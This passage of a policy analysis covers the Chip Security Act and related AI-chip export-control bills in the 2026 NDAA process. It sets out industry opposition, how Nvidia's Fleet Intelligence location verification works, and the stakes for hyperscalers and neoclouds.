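Huizenga and Mast had both drafted their texts as additions to the bill, which suggests that it didn't already contain them, so the version the House passed almost certainly lacked a chip security mandate. Its semiconductor provisions dealt mainly with Chinese chips rather than exports of American chips to China. One amendment banned the purchase of certain semiconductors made on Chinese silicon carbide wafers, and another provision urged allies to keep Chinese chips out of their defense supply chains, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*.

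The House bill also carried the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. The fight over combining the two bills had contributed to an early setback. In June, a group of Republicans joined Democrats to defeat the procedural vote that would have brought the defense bill to the floor, as Breaking Defense reported in *House GOP defectors tank procedural vote to bring NDAA to floor* (2026). Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, called the Republican plan a "shell game" and predicted that the plan would fail even if the combined bill passed the House.

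The House passed the $1.15 trillion defense bill on July 22, mostly along party lines. MeriTalk reported the vote as 219–206, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reported it as 216–212. Either margin is thin for a bill that usually attracts support from both parties. During the debate, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers acknowledged that some members disliked parts of the bill. He called it "just a single step in a long process" (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

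### How the Senate picked up the three bills

The chip measures fared better in the Senate. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, news emerged on July 14 that the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill would include the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble before or during the floor debate. A measure in the package doesn't need its own vote, so getting it included can matter more than persuading the last few skeptics.

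*Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by Jim Banks's office, took the inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators. Banks and Warren had led the push. According to the report, the administration had not publicly stated its views on the three bills and might now have to. The technology industry opposed all three but lobbied differently on each.

The amendment did not get a quick vote or become law in July. On the same day, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. Warren's party was thus blocking a bill that could have carried measures she wanted. The Senate had still not begun debate when the House passed its own version eight days later.

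The chip measures were then in a position somewhat like that of the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. They had backing in the Senate but were apparently absent from the House bill, so House leaders would have to accept them in the final negotiations, which is why the August letter went to Johnson and Scalise. Outside supporters had also pressed Congress before the Senate package took shape. In June, FDD Action (2026) released a coalition letter that asked Congress to use the defense bill for stronger controls on AI chips.

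Unlike in 2025, the House committee responsible for export controls had now approved all three measures, and it had passed the Chip Security Act without a dissenting vote. To keep them out of the defense bill, a House leader would have had to go against the wishes of Mast, the committee's Republican chair.

### Traveling with two other bills

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, the Overwatch Act covers sales of finished chips, and the Chip Security Act covers what happens to chips after export. The table gives each measure's terms as Faisal and the July news report described them, along with the June version of the Chip Security Act.

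| | Main effect | Who would feel it most | How it has softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires safeguards that can detect diversion of exported AI chips | Chip designers, exporters and foreign data centers | Commerce may accept audits or company attestations |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; addresses remote access to chips in foreign data centers | Nvidia, other chip designers and Chinese AI companies | The ban shrank from two years to 18 months |
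| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China, with 150 days for allies to align their controls | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan | Companies may service restricted tools in China with US permission instead of facing an outright ban |

The Chip Security Act gains mainly from being in a bill that Congress has to act on, but the two companion bills also bring it supporters with other priorities. Banks cares most about the Overwatch Act but has pressed for the whole package. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Banks introduced the Senate version of that act on April 30 with five original cosponsors: the Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto, and the Republicans Cotton and Pete Ricketts. Democrats who signed up for a sales ban now have a reason to defend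 a package that also contains chip tracking.

A mandate may also benefit from public support for limiting chip sales to China. Banks cited a December 2026 survey from the Ronald Reagan Institute, in which 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. That question bears directly on the Overwatch Act. It doesn't measure support for location checks in chips or views on their costs, but a senator can use the same result to defend the whole package.

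The companion bills may also draw some of the opposition away from the Chip Security Act. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China is a more obvious commercial threat to Nvidia than a requirement that Commerce could meet partly through audits. Negotiators can shorten the ban or loosen the servicing rules for ASML and still tell supporters that the package survived. The Chip Security Act already contained many of its concessions when it entered the Senate package.

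Packaging the chip security provision with other bills also exposes it to their opponents, though. The Overwatch Act would reduce the president's freedom to decide what China can buy, which gives the White House a reason unrelated to tracking to resist. The MATCH Act could draw opposition from abroad. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so it has a stake in the defense bill even though the Chip Security Act would barely affect it. If negotiators dropped the package to settle either dispute, the chip security provision could be lost too.

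Negotiators could accept one of the three measures and reject the others. The Chip Security Act could plausibly survive because it allows sales to continue, but it might also be easier to give up for the same reason. A supporter who mainly wants to stop Blackwell sales might trade chip tracking for a longer ban.

Relying on the defense bill is another risk. Disputes over the voting law, the Iran war and the overall cost have all caused trouble for it in 2026, and the chip bills' sponsors control none of them. Negotiators also work in private, so they can easily change important wording without a recorded vote. Replacing "shall" with "may" in the main requirement would keep the Chip Security Act in the defense bill but remove the mandate. Until the final text is public, news that the act is in the bill is little evidence of its strength.

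On balance, adding the Chip Security Act to the Senate package still seems worth the risks. The act passed committee unanimously but didn't get a quick vote in the full House, and when Huizenga offered it as an amendment, it didn't make the approved list. The Senate package gave it a route around the House floor but made it dependent on other people's disputes.

### Status on December 7, 2026

Scott gave approval on December 3, shortly before opening the Banking Committee's hearing with Huang. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). It was preparing to question how Lutnick's department had handled its existing duties and also to give the department a new one, writing the chip security rules.

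On December 5, at a defense forum in California, Banks urged the Senate to pass the export-control measures without delay. He said they were "baked into that bill" and that passing them was "what we're about to do in the Senate NDAA", IANS reported. On December 7, Scott told Fox News he was confident that three major bills could become law in December alongside the next legislation to pass Congress.

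Both senators were describing what they expected to happen. One House committee had approved the Chip Security Act, the Senate's July package included it, and leaders had agreed to put it in the final defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass the same text, and then the president had to sign it or Congress had to override a veto. If Congress doesn't pass the act, in the defense bill or some other way, before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, the act will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

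## Why have chipmakers opposed a mandate, and what have they offered instead?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's main trade group, argued against the Chip Security Act as it moved through Congress. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. But on November 30 Nvidia, an SIA member, announced that it would require some foreign customers to run software that can verify where their chips are. The announcement weakened the claim that tracking may be infeasible, but it let Nvidia decide how the tracking would work.

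### The trade groups, AMD and Intel

The SIA had already joined TechNet and other trade groups in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, Transformer reported. They suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that evaluates security technology, lead it. They also wanted Congress to give export enforcement agencies more resources before imposing any technical requirement. More investigators would help, but they would still need a way to decide which chips to look for.

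AMD and Intel also design AI processors, and both have long been SIA members. The association's letters are weak evidence of what either company would accept, because members of a trade group may privately disagree with its collective positions. Their interests also differ from Nvidia's, because a mandate could cost Nvidia less than its rivals. Nvidia has monitoring software that it could offer the Commerce Department as a way to comply, while a competitor without an equivalent would have to build one or rely on audits.

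### Security: location checks and kill switches

Nvidia made its fullest public argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. It opposed any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent, arguing that such controls "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Security engineers normally layer safeguards so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system, but anyone who gained control of a kill switch could shut down a great many machines at once. Nvidia added that the law sensibly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, such as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in earlier processors, rather than create them. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a failed government encryption project of the 1990s.

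This is a strong case against remote shut-off, but much of it doesn't apply to a location check. A timing check only measures how quickly a chip replies to a server, and it doesn't have to give that server any power over the chip. A hacker who took over the server couldn't use the check itself to turn the chips off, but could falsify locations or steal a list of where the chips are, which would be valuable to a thief or a foreign military.

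Some risk remains, because any added code can contain mistakes, and a mistake in firmware can be serious. Commerce could avoid adding code by choosing audits. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (November 2026) argued that moving the act through the defense bill was inhibiting debate, which is a fair criticism.

The bill would also not cover most of the products Nvidia cited. The company's statement listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use its processors, but the June text covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers.

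Even Nvidia's August 2025 statement accepted some monitoring. Nvidia rejected the comparison between a kill switch and a phone owner's ability to find or wipe a lost phone, because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A compulsory location check would fall between an optional software feature and a hardware backdoor, since it could run as ordinary software visible to the user, but the user could not decline it.

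Chipmakers have reason to worry about what might follow the Chip Security Act. CSIS described a draft of the act as prohibiting features that would disable chips without due process. The June text is weaker because it only avoids directing Commerce to require a kill switch. Foster, the Illinois Democrat who first proposed a boot lock, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip and verification of that license before the chip could connect. Nvidia's security argument would apply much more strongly to that bill than to the Chip Security Act.

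### Feasibility at scale

In July 2025, the trade groups pointed out that no one has yet run a mandatory location system on millions of chips when some of their owners want to defeat it. They added that many data centers have little or no internet connection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* went further, calling real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale". It argued that the data would mean little without extensive supporting infrastructure and reliable cooperation from other countries.

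The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the act, replied that the trade groups had created a Catch-22 by opposing deployment until the technology had been validated at global scale, which requires deploying it. The center also quoted Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and pointed to the working prototypes on H100 chips. For sites that stay offline, it noted that the bill allows on-site audits.

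Neither side is entirely right about testing. A prototype that works when the owner cooperates is little evidence that it would work against a smuggler, but Commerce could start with resellers in a few high-risk countries instead of every chip, and expand the system if the results were good. The testing period that CSET recommended would allow this.

CSET's approach would still leave few acceptable methods. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, said a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. He said only physical inspections and timing checks currently met all four criteria. Inventory software, mailed-in chips, video tours and satellite positioning fell short on security.

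The SIA's phrase "potentially infeasible" describes the May 2025 bills better than the text Congress was considering in late 2026. Under the June text, Commerce could accept audits, and inspecting a data center is certainly feasible. The methods Commerce accepts are much less certain to catch many smugglers.

### Cost

CSET described the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The timing network itself looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. If the servers covered a million chips, that would be $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

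That figure leaves out the cost of investigating alerts and delaying legitimate sales. Inspections would carry these costs too. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. This gives the industry an awkward choice, because the audits that best answer its security objection are the less economical way to find smuggled chips.

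Smaller companies may feel the administrative burden most. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He said customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". His complaint was mainly about BIS's November rules, which require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A location requirement would add to that work unless Commerce let it replace some of the other checks.

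### Trust among foreign customers

A foreign government may not want its data centers to report to a system that the US government ordered. Transformer described the fear that a mandate would drive buyers away from American technology, leaving safeguards on chips that fewer people wanted. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepted that companies had "valid commercial reasons" to verify locations, but warned that a government mandate would create the impression of growing US control over American AI products. On this view, a customer might accept a supplier's software but refuse the same software if a law required it.

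Engineering can't fully answer that objection, because a customer who distrusts the US government may not believe what it says the software does. The best reply is that verification may help sales. In June 2026 six companies told congressional leaders that better verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals", and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A buyer who needs a US license anyway may be unable to get chips without monitoring. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would promise to use Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval.

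Both arguments are predictions about what buyers will do. Nvidia's new requirement should provide some evidence, since customers who object to reporting to the US government also have reason to object to this requirement, under which foreign companies must accept monitoring by an American supplier and make the results available for US government audits.

### How Nvidia's account of smuggling changed

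In May 2025, the month Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* presented the new legislation as a demand that Nvidia prove Huang's claim.

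Servers are too heavy to smuggle in a backpack, but smugglers can still ship them as freight. Court cases and journalists have since revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Tavenner cited an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

Nvidia had commercial and legal reasons not to look too closely at where its chips ended up. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* argues that the company grew by selling to anyone, without needing to know where the chips went. A location check could also give Nvidia the kind of knowledge that makes a supplier liable when a reseller diverts chips. But ignorance isn't a safe defense, as Warren reminded Nvidia in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. She wrote that proceeding despite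 warning signs can count as knowledge, and that deliberately ignoring them can lead to a harsher penalty.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that would become Fleet Intelligence, stressing that customers would choose whether to install it and that Nvidia chips had no tracking hardware. Newsroom America reported that the company declined to elaborate to Reuters on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

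In an account published on November 12, 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives said, "yeah, of course we can do this." He added, "They never put anything in writing," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

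The account comes from one of the bill's cosponsors, but it's plausible because it fits the earlier Nvidia statement that the Center for AI Safety quoted, and because Nvidia was already distributing software with some of the necessary functions. Still, it doesn't show that the SIA was lying. An engineer could truthfully say that Nvidia can build a timing check and still doubt that it would work on millions of chips controlled by adversaries.

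Less than three weeks later, after BIS had tightened its rules, Nvidia said that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and called for industry and government to work together. In it, he took no position on the Chip Security Act, but said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully.

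Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planning to. Even if that is true, a supplier can misjudge its customers, and a location check could reveal that a trusted customer's chips had disappeared.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

A data center operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips. The agent collects readings such as temperature, errors and the state of network links, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can see its machines on a dashboard, grouped by the site where it enrolled them. Nvidia designed the agent to read a machine's settings without changing them, so it can't serve as a kill switch. Nvidia also published the code so that customers can inspect what the agent collects.

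The system assesses location by combining information from the server with reply times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The agent also monitors Hopper chips, but without the signed integrity checks that newer chips support, so the owner of a Hopper server could probably send false readings more easily.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), drawing on a Tech Times account of CSET's work, reports that timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell two nearby data centers apart.

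More than 100,000 data center chips now run Fleet Intelligence. The deployment is substantial, but it mainly tests the software with willing customers. Smugglers may have moved more than four times that many chips into China in two years, by Tavenner's figure.

The hardest customers to monitor are those who never install the agent. Nvidia could treat missing reports from a chip as a warning, but only if it knew the chip should be reporting. It often sells through server makers, distributors and resellers, so it may not know who has a given chip. CSET recommended making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of ownership. A smuggler's front company could also avoid a requirement aimed at neoclouds by claiming to be a university or an ordinary business.

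### A supplier's rule and a law

Nvidia can enforce its requirement by withholding benefits that customers want. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status. This gives Nvidia influence over companies that depend on it for chips, but less over someone who buys chips secondhand and doesn't plan to buy from Nvidia.

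The table compares the November requirement with the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which was not law as of December 7.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Non-US neoclouds | Companies that Commerce names, for covered chips from any US designer |
| Method | Fleet Intelligence | Audits, company attestations, timing checks or other methods that Commerce accepts |
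| Start | Nvidia has not announced a date | Final rule due within a year of enactment |
| Information for BIS | Customers can use the results in BIS audits; Nvidia has not described any wider sharing | Commerce may require reports when a check cannot rule out diversion |
| Refusal | Nvidia has not announced the consequences | Exporting a covered chip without an accepted safeguard would be illegal |
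| Ending the requirement | Nvidia can drop or change it | Congress can repeal it, or Commerce can waive it after making formal findings |

The law wouldn't necessarily be stricter for a particular customer than Nvidia's software. If Commerce accepted annual audits for neoclouds, the software could reveal a missing chip sooner. The law's main advantage is that Nvidia couldn't abandon monitoring when sales slowed or political attention moved elsewhere. It would also cover Nvidia's competitors, so a customer couldn't escape monitoring by switching to another American supplier.

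Nvidia also has a conflict of interest in checking its own customers. If it reported missing chips, it could lose a buyer and face questions about why it made the sale. For this reason, CSET recommended that an independent organization certified by BIS run the timing and reporting servers.

### Lobbying and commercial interests

Federal lobbying reports don't show exactly how much Nvidia has spent against the Chip Security Act. Organizations disclose a total for each quarter and list the subjects and bills they worked on, but they don't divide the money among those bills. The reports therefore can't confirm Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 measure that negotiators dropped from the defense bill, though that amount may be right as a total for Nvidia's lobbying.

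Nvidia also helps pay for the SIA's opposition, since members fund the trade group. The SIA's technical objections could still be right. Its members know more than most outsiders about how chips fail, and they would have to deal with the consequences of a badly designed requirement.

Some supporters have a commercial interest too. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply and the American Security Fund, urges Congress to pass the act. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, and the paper's subtitle refers to "leveraging existing location verification technology". A mandate could create a new market for that technology. The six companies that wrote to Congress in June also expected to benefit, through more chip sales. Their support shows that some companies in the industry would gain from a mandate, which lawmakers can point out if they are accused of simply burdening American business.

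### Forestalling a mandate or preparing for one

Nvidia probably hoped that its November announcement would influence Congress. It came three days before Huang's hearing, as lawmakers were deciding what to put in the defense bill. In the same release, Nvidia supported legislation to authorize BIS's new rules on remote access to chips. On smuggling, it offered only to work with Congress and the administration. It did not endorse the Chip Security Act, which suggests that it did not want the act to pass.

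If the aim was to make a law seem unnecessary, it had not worked by December 7. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He also signaled support for the chip bills that day and later proposed tracking that would go beyond the June text.

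Whatever Nvidia intended, Fleet Intelligence makes a mandate easier to implement. The June text limits Commerce's first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and the industry will struggle to argue that a technique is infeasible when Nvidia requires its own customers to use it. Neoclouds that install the software now will also have less to do if Commerce later requires something similar.

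The same head start could help Nvidia weaken the requirement. Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as it stands, with Nvidia running the servers and deciding which failures deserve attention. The department would have to consult companies while writing the rule, and Nvidia knows far more than BIS about what its software can detect. By early December, Nvidia had a better chance of shaping the Commerce rule than of persuading Congress that no law was needed.

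## What do cloud companies stand to gain or lose?

Nvidia's largest customers, including Microsoft and Amazon, don't share its interests. In 2025, Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, a chip export bill that Nvidia was fighting, and Amazon reportedly supported it in private. Neither company appears to have commented publicly on the Chip Security Act, even though it could require them to account for every AI chip in their foreign data centers. The likely reason is that the Chip Security Act so far offers them little of value, unlike the GAIN AI Act.

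### Why buyers and sellers disagree

Nvidia earns money from any customer it may legally supply, including Chinese ones, while a hyperscaler benefits from having fewer rival buyers. When chips are scarce, a chip sold to Alibaba or Tencent is one that Microsoft can't buy, and it also strengthens a competing cloud. The quantities could be large. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

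Selling older chips to China still conflicts with supplying American companies. ARI's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) pointed out that Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, needs the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as the chips American companies want.

Hyperscalers have much more reason to want looser controls on chip exports to countries other than China. In February 2025 Microsoft urged the Trump administration to relax the Biden administration's caps on chip exports to many countries. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft urges Trump administration to relax chip export curbs* (2025), Microsoft was running or building data centers in several of those countries, including the United Arab Emirates, where it partnered with the local AI company G42. Hyperscalers therefore benefit from strict rules on China and loose rules almost everywhere else,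 while Nvidia would like loose rules for both.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also design their own AI chips. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia but could give them extra duties under the Chip Security Act. The June 2026 text covers data center chips that are "functionally equivalent" to listed chips, whoever designs them. If Google shipped its own processors to a data center in Singapore, it could be responsible as designer, exporter and operator. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

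### What Microsoft and Amazon supported

The Wall Street Journal reported Amazon's support for the bill in November 2025. According to Reuters' summary, carried in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), Microsoft had publicly backed the bill, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staffers that they supported it. Meta and Google had taken no position, and the summary did not mention Oracle. The evidence is firmer for Microsoft than for Amazon, because Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's account and Amazon did not immediately comment.

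Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said it would give cloud companies preferential access to scarce chips for their data centers worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company seeking a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese buyer would first have had to offer them publicly to Americans for at least 15 business days and certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the same or similar chips.

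A less noticed part of the bill could have been worth as much to a hyperscaler. It created an export-license exemption for a "trusted United States person", which could ship chips to any country not on the bill's list of countries of concern, as long as it owned and controlled them once they were running. To qualify, a company would have had to

- protect its chips against diversion with physical security and cybersecurity measures
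- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States
- have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern
- undergo annual audits or submit annual attestations.

Under this exemption, Microsoft could have sent chips to its own data centers in the Emirates without a license, but not chips that G42 would own. The bill also exempted chips made only for internal use from the priority rule. That might have covered the hyperscalers' own processors, although it was unclear from the text whether renting a chip to cloud customers counted as internal use.

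By backing the GAIN AI Act, Microsoft accepted the principle that a cloud company might agree to security rules and yearly audits in return for easier exports. The bill's conditions resembled some of the methods in the Chip Security Act, but supporting the bill isn't the same as supporting chip tracking.

The two companies' support was not enough to keep the provision in that year's defense bill. In March 2026, Jim Banks was still urging Congress to pass it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

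### Silence on the Chip Security Act

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle do not appear to have taken public positions on the Chip Security Act in their own names. Some may have lobbied on the bill privately, as Amazon reportedly did on the GAIN AI Act.

The closest thing to a collective view comes from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose 80 members include cloud and semiconductor companies. In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) opposed the act "in its current form", arguing that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free". It asked Congress to support a study of location verification instead and endorsed a $122 million budget increase for BIS. In a later article for DQ India, ITI's Mike Flynn argued that the act would push important foreign customers toward suppliers outside the United States. House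 drafts had by then offered US companies the option of certifying their own chips, but this concession had not ended ITI's opposition.

ITI was right to caution that its letter did not give the position of any one company. In the same letter, it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft, a longtime ITI member, was publicly supporting two months later. ITI also has to represent chipmakers. Although hyperscalers did not stop the group from opposing the Chip Security Act, its opposition doesn't show that any of them wanted it to oppose the bill.

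### Google's tracking of its own chips

Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in May 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others throughout its data centers "for security purposes". Google did not respond to a request for comment, and Reuters did not describe the tracking method.

If the account is right, a company can keep track of AI chips across a worldwide network. That weakens the trade groups' claim that tracking may be infeasible, but only when the chips' owner wants tracking to work. Google controls its buildings and networks and has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are, so ordinary inventory software could be enough, and it may not use timing checks.

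Google's tracking is better evidence about incentives because the company apparently chose to pay for this information when no law required it. Theft is one plausible reason, although Reuters didn't name it. If a contractor steals a server, the owner loses it whether or not it ends up in China. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act also appealed to owners' interests by listing theft, along with diversion, among the dangers exported chips need protection from.

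Other hyperscalers probably keep similar records, because they have to find and replace failed equipment. Their main new cost under a mandate would be making those records reliable enough to submit to the government.

Cloud companies could also host the landmark servers for timing checks. Transformer reported that the demonstration on H100 chips used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that anyone can rent. The network would be too cheap for the income to matter to a hyperscaler. Google would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the landmarks that checked its own chips, because it would control both ends of the measurement.

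### Possible gains from a mandate

The Chip Security Act might free up some chips by making smuggling harder, but nobody has shown how many of them would go to hyperscalers. The act would not give American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

Company attestation is probably the most useful provision for cloud companies. Hyperscalers are unusually well placed to show the continuous, secure control it requires, because they typically own the chips, run the buildings and employ the people who maintain the machines.

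Attestation also helps when a chip's location doesn't show who owns it. In an example from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a Chinese shell company. Google could sign an attestation for its own chips, while a shell company should fail the Commerce Department's test of control.

Attestation could also give hyperscalers an advantage over smaller rivals. A company with thousands of compliance and security staff can spread the cost over a huge number of chips, while a small operator might have to pay for outside inspections or install new software. This is an inference, and no hyperscaler has publicly said it wants a mandate for this reason.

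Faster export approval is the gain with the most support in the documents, but the promise has become vaguer. The July 2025 draft said that chip security mechanisms could lead to "streamlined and larger shipments" for foreign partners, and it named faster license processing as a possible reward for adopting improved mechanisms. The June 2026 text still tells Commerce to develop incentives but no longer names that one. It also asks for any recommendations on loosening controls by country, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have rewarded individual companies. The six companies that wrote to Congress in June 2026 also predicted larger transactions and broader chip agreements, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), but the June 2026 text guarantees neither these gains nor faster approval.

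### Possible costs

A company that attests takes on legal risk, because breaking the act's rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction. Suppose a hyperscaler attests that it has 50,000 chips in Malaysia and an auditor finds 49,900. The missing 100 might have been smuggled, or someone might have scrapped them without updating the records. The act does not specify how Commerce should treat an honest mistake. The duty to control repairs covers only those that the company carries out or directly supervises, so the company apparently wouldn't have to vouch for what happened to a chip at an outside repair shop.

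The June 2026 text also widens who can be required to supply information. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce could choose to keep a record of exported chips, but could demand details for it only from holders of a license or other export authorization. The newer text extends this to anyone involved in the chips' design, sale, physical security or oversight, which would include data center operators. The record could name each chip's "current end-user", a term the text doesn't define. If Commerce decided that a cloud company's customers were end-users, the company might have to tell the US government who rents its chips.

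That would make an existing commercial problem worse. Many foreign customers worry that American law can reach data they store with American clouds. An attestation that a set of chips is in Dublin reveals nothing about customers' data, but cloud companies would find it much harder to defend disclosing a list of customers. The June text allows flexibility for countries with their own privacy or data laws, which might help, but it leaves the Commerce Department to work out the solution.

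Cloud companies could also object if Commerce required a particular monitoring software product. Fleet Intelligence, for example, sends Nvidia readings on how busy a customer's chips are. Hyperscalers negotiate prices with Nvidia and design competing chips, so they have good reason not to share details of their operations with it. Their objection is inferred from this commercial position, because Nvidia's November requirement doesn't cover them.

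### Why neoclouds are more exposed

A neocloud's position depends heavily on where it is headquartered. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, could attest for its European data centers on the same terms as Microsoft. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, would need Commerce to judge it "reliable". The June text isn't clear about what a foreign company would have to prove, because the detailed test of control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

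Foreign neoclouds also face more suspicion. Lau and colleagues described Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer that has faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. An honest competitor in the region might welcome a trusted way to show that its chips are still in place, especially now that it needs a US license to buy more. The same check would be a serious threat to a company that resells chips illegally.

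Many neoclouds may worry more about losing Chinese tenants. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad and feared a remote-access bill that had already passed the House. A location check alone would not end this business, because a chip rented over the internet stays where it is supposed to be. Under the June text, Commerce would study ways to detect illegally "accessed" chips, but the compulsory requirement covers only diversion.

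Other measures, including the BIS rule of November 2026, deal with remote use more directly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar introduced a gentler proposal, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). American hyperscalers could accept that more easily than a requirement to list their customers. Foreign neoclouds that depend on Chinese tenants have more to lose from any rule on remote use, but they probably have less influence in Congress.

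### What could change their positions

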